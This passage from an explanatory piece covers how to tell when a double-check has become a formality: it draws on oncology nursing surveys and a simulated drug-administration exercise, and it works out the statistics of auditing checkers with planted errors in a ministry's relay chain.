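A second signature on a form is weak evidence that a second person checked it. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28 per cent of the nurses surveyed agreed that the double-check is often a superficial routine. Nearly half acknowledged that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a check. Yet only 7 per cent thought there were too many checks.

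Several signs suggest that a check has become a formality:

- The checker hears the expected answer first, or doesn't have the original document to hand.
- A long table takes no longer to check than a single figure.
- Junior staff never question the work of senior staff. The nursing review by Zhao and colleagues mentions this reluctance, along with time pressure and interruptions.
- The checker almost never objects.

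The last of these is easy to test against the records. After a single relay in the ministry's chain, a working checker should send back about 35 figures in 1,000. The chance that it would pass 200 in a row without an objection is less than 1 in 1,000.

A long run without objections could also mean that the relays have become more accurate. To find out, the ministry can plant known errors. Five are enough to expose a check that has stopped working, because a checker with a 70 per cent catch rate would miss all five only about twice in 1,000 audits. Estimating the catch rate takes more, and even if the checker finds 42 of 60 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 80 per cent.

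It helps to watch how people check as well as count what they find. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug administration with planted hazards. They typically spotted or avoided six of the eight hazards, but carried out only one of the seven steps of the double-check. The overall score also doesn't show serious gaps, such as the 45 per cent of staff who missed an allergy in the patient's records.

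The ministry can also use planted errors to test whether two readers are independent, but this takes a larger trial. The first reader in the opening example misses only one false claim in ten, so 500 planted errors would leave about 50 to test the second reader on. The ministry could save effort by reusing real errors that the first reader has missed.

Real errors are better test material than invented ones, as with repeated checks by one model. Dai and colleagues tested on LiveCodeBench with 1,618 wrong programs that people had submitted and 969 that a language model had made by adding a bug to a correct program.

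Checkers who know that an audit is under way will probably look harder, so the ministry should spread planted errors over ordinary working days. It also needs a list of every planted error and someone to remove the missed ones before the report moves on, because an error left in could send tankers to the wrong village.
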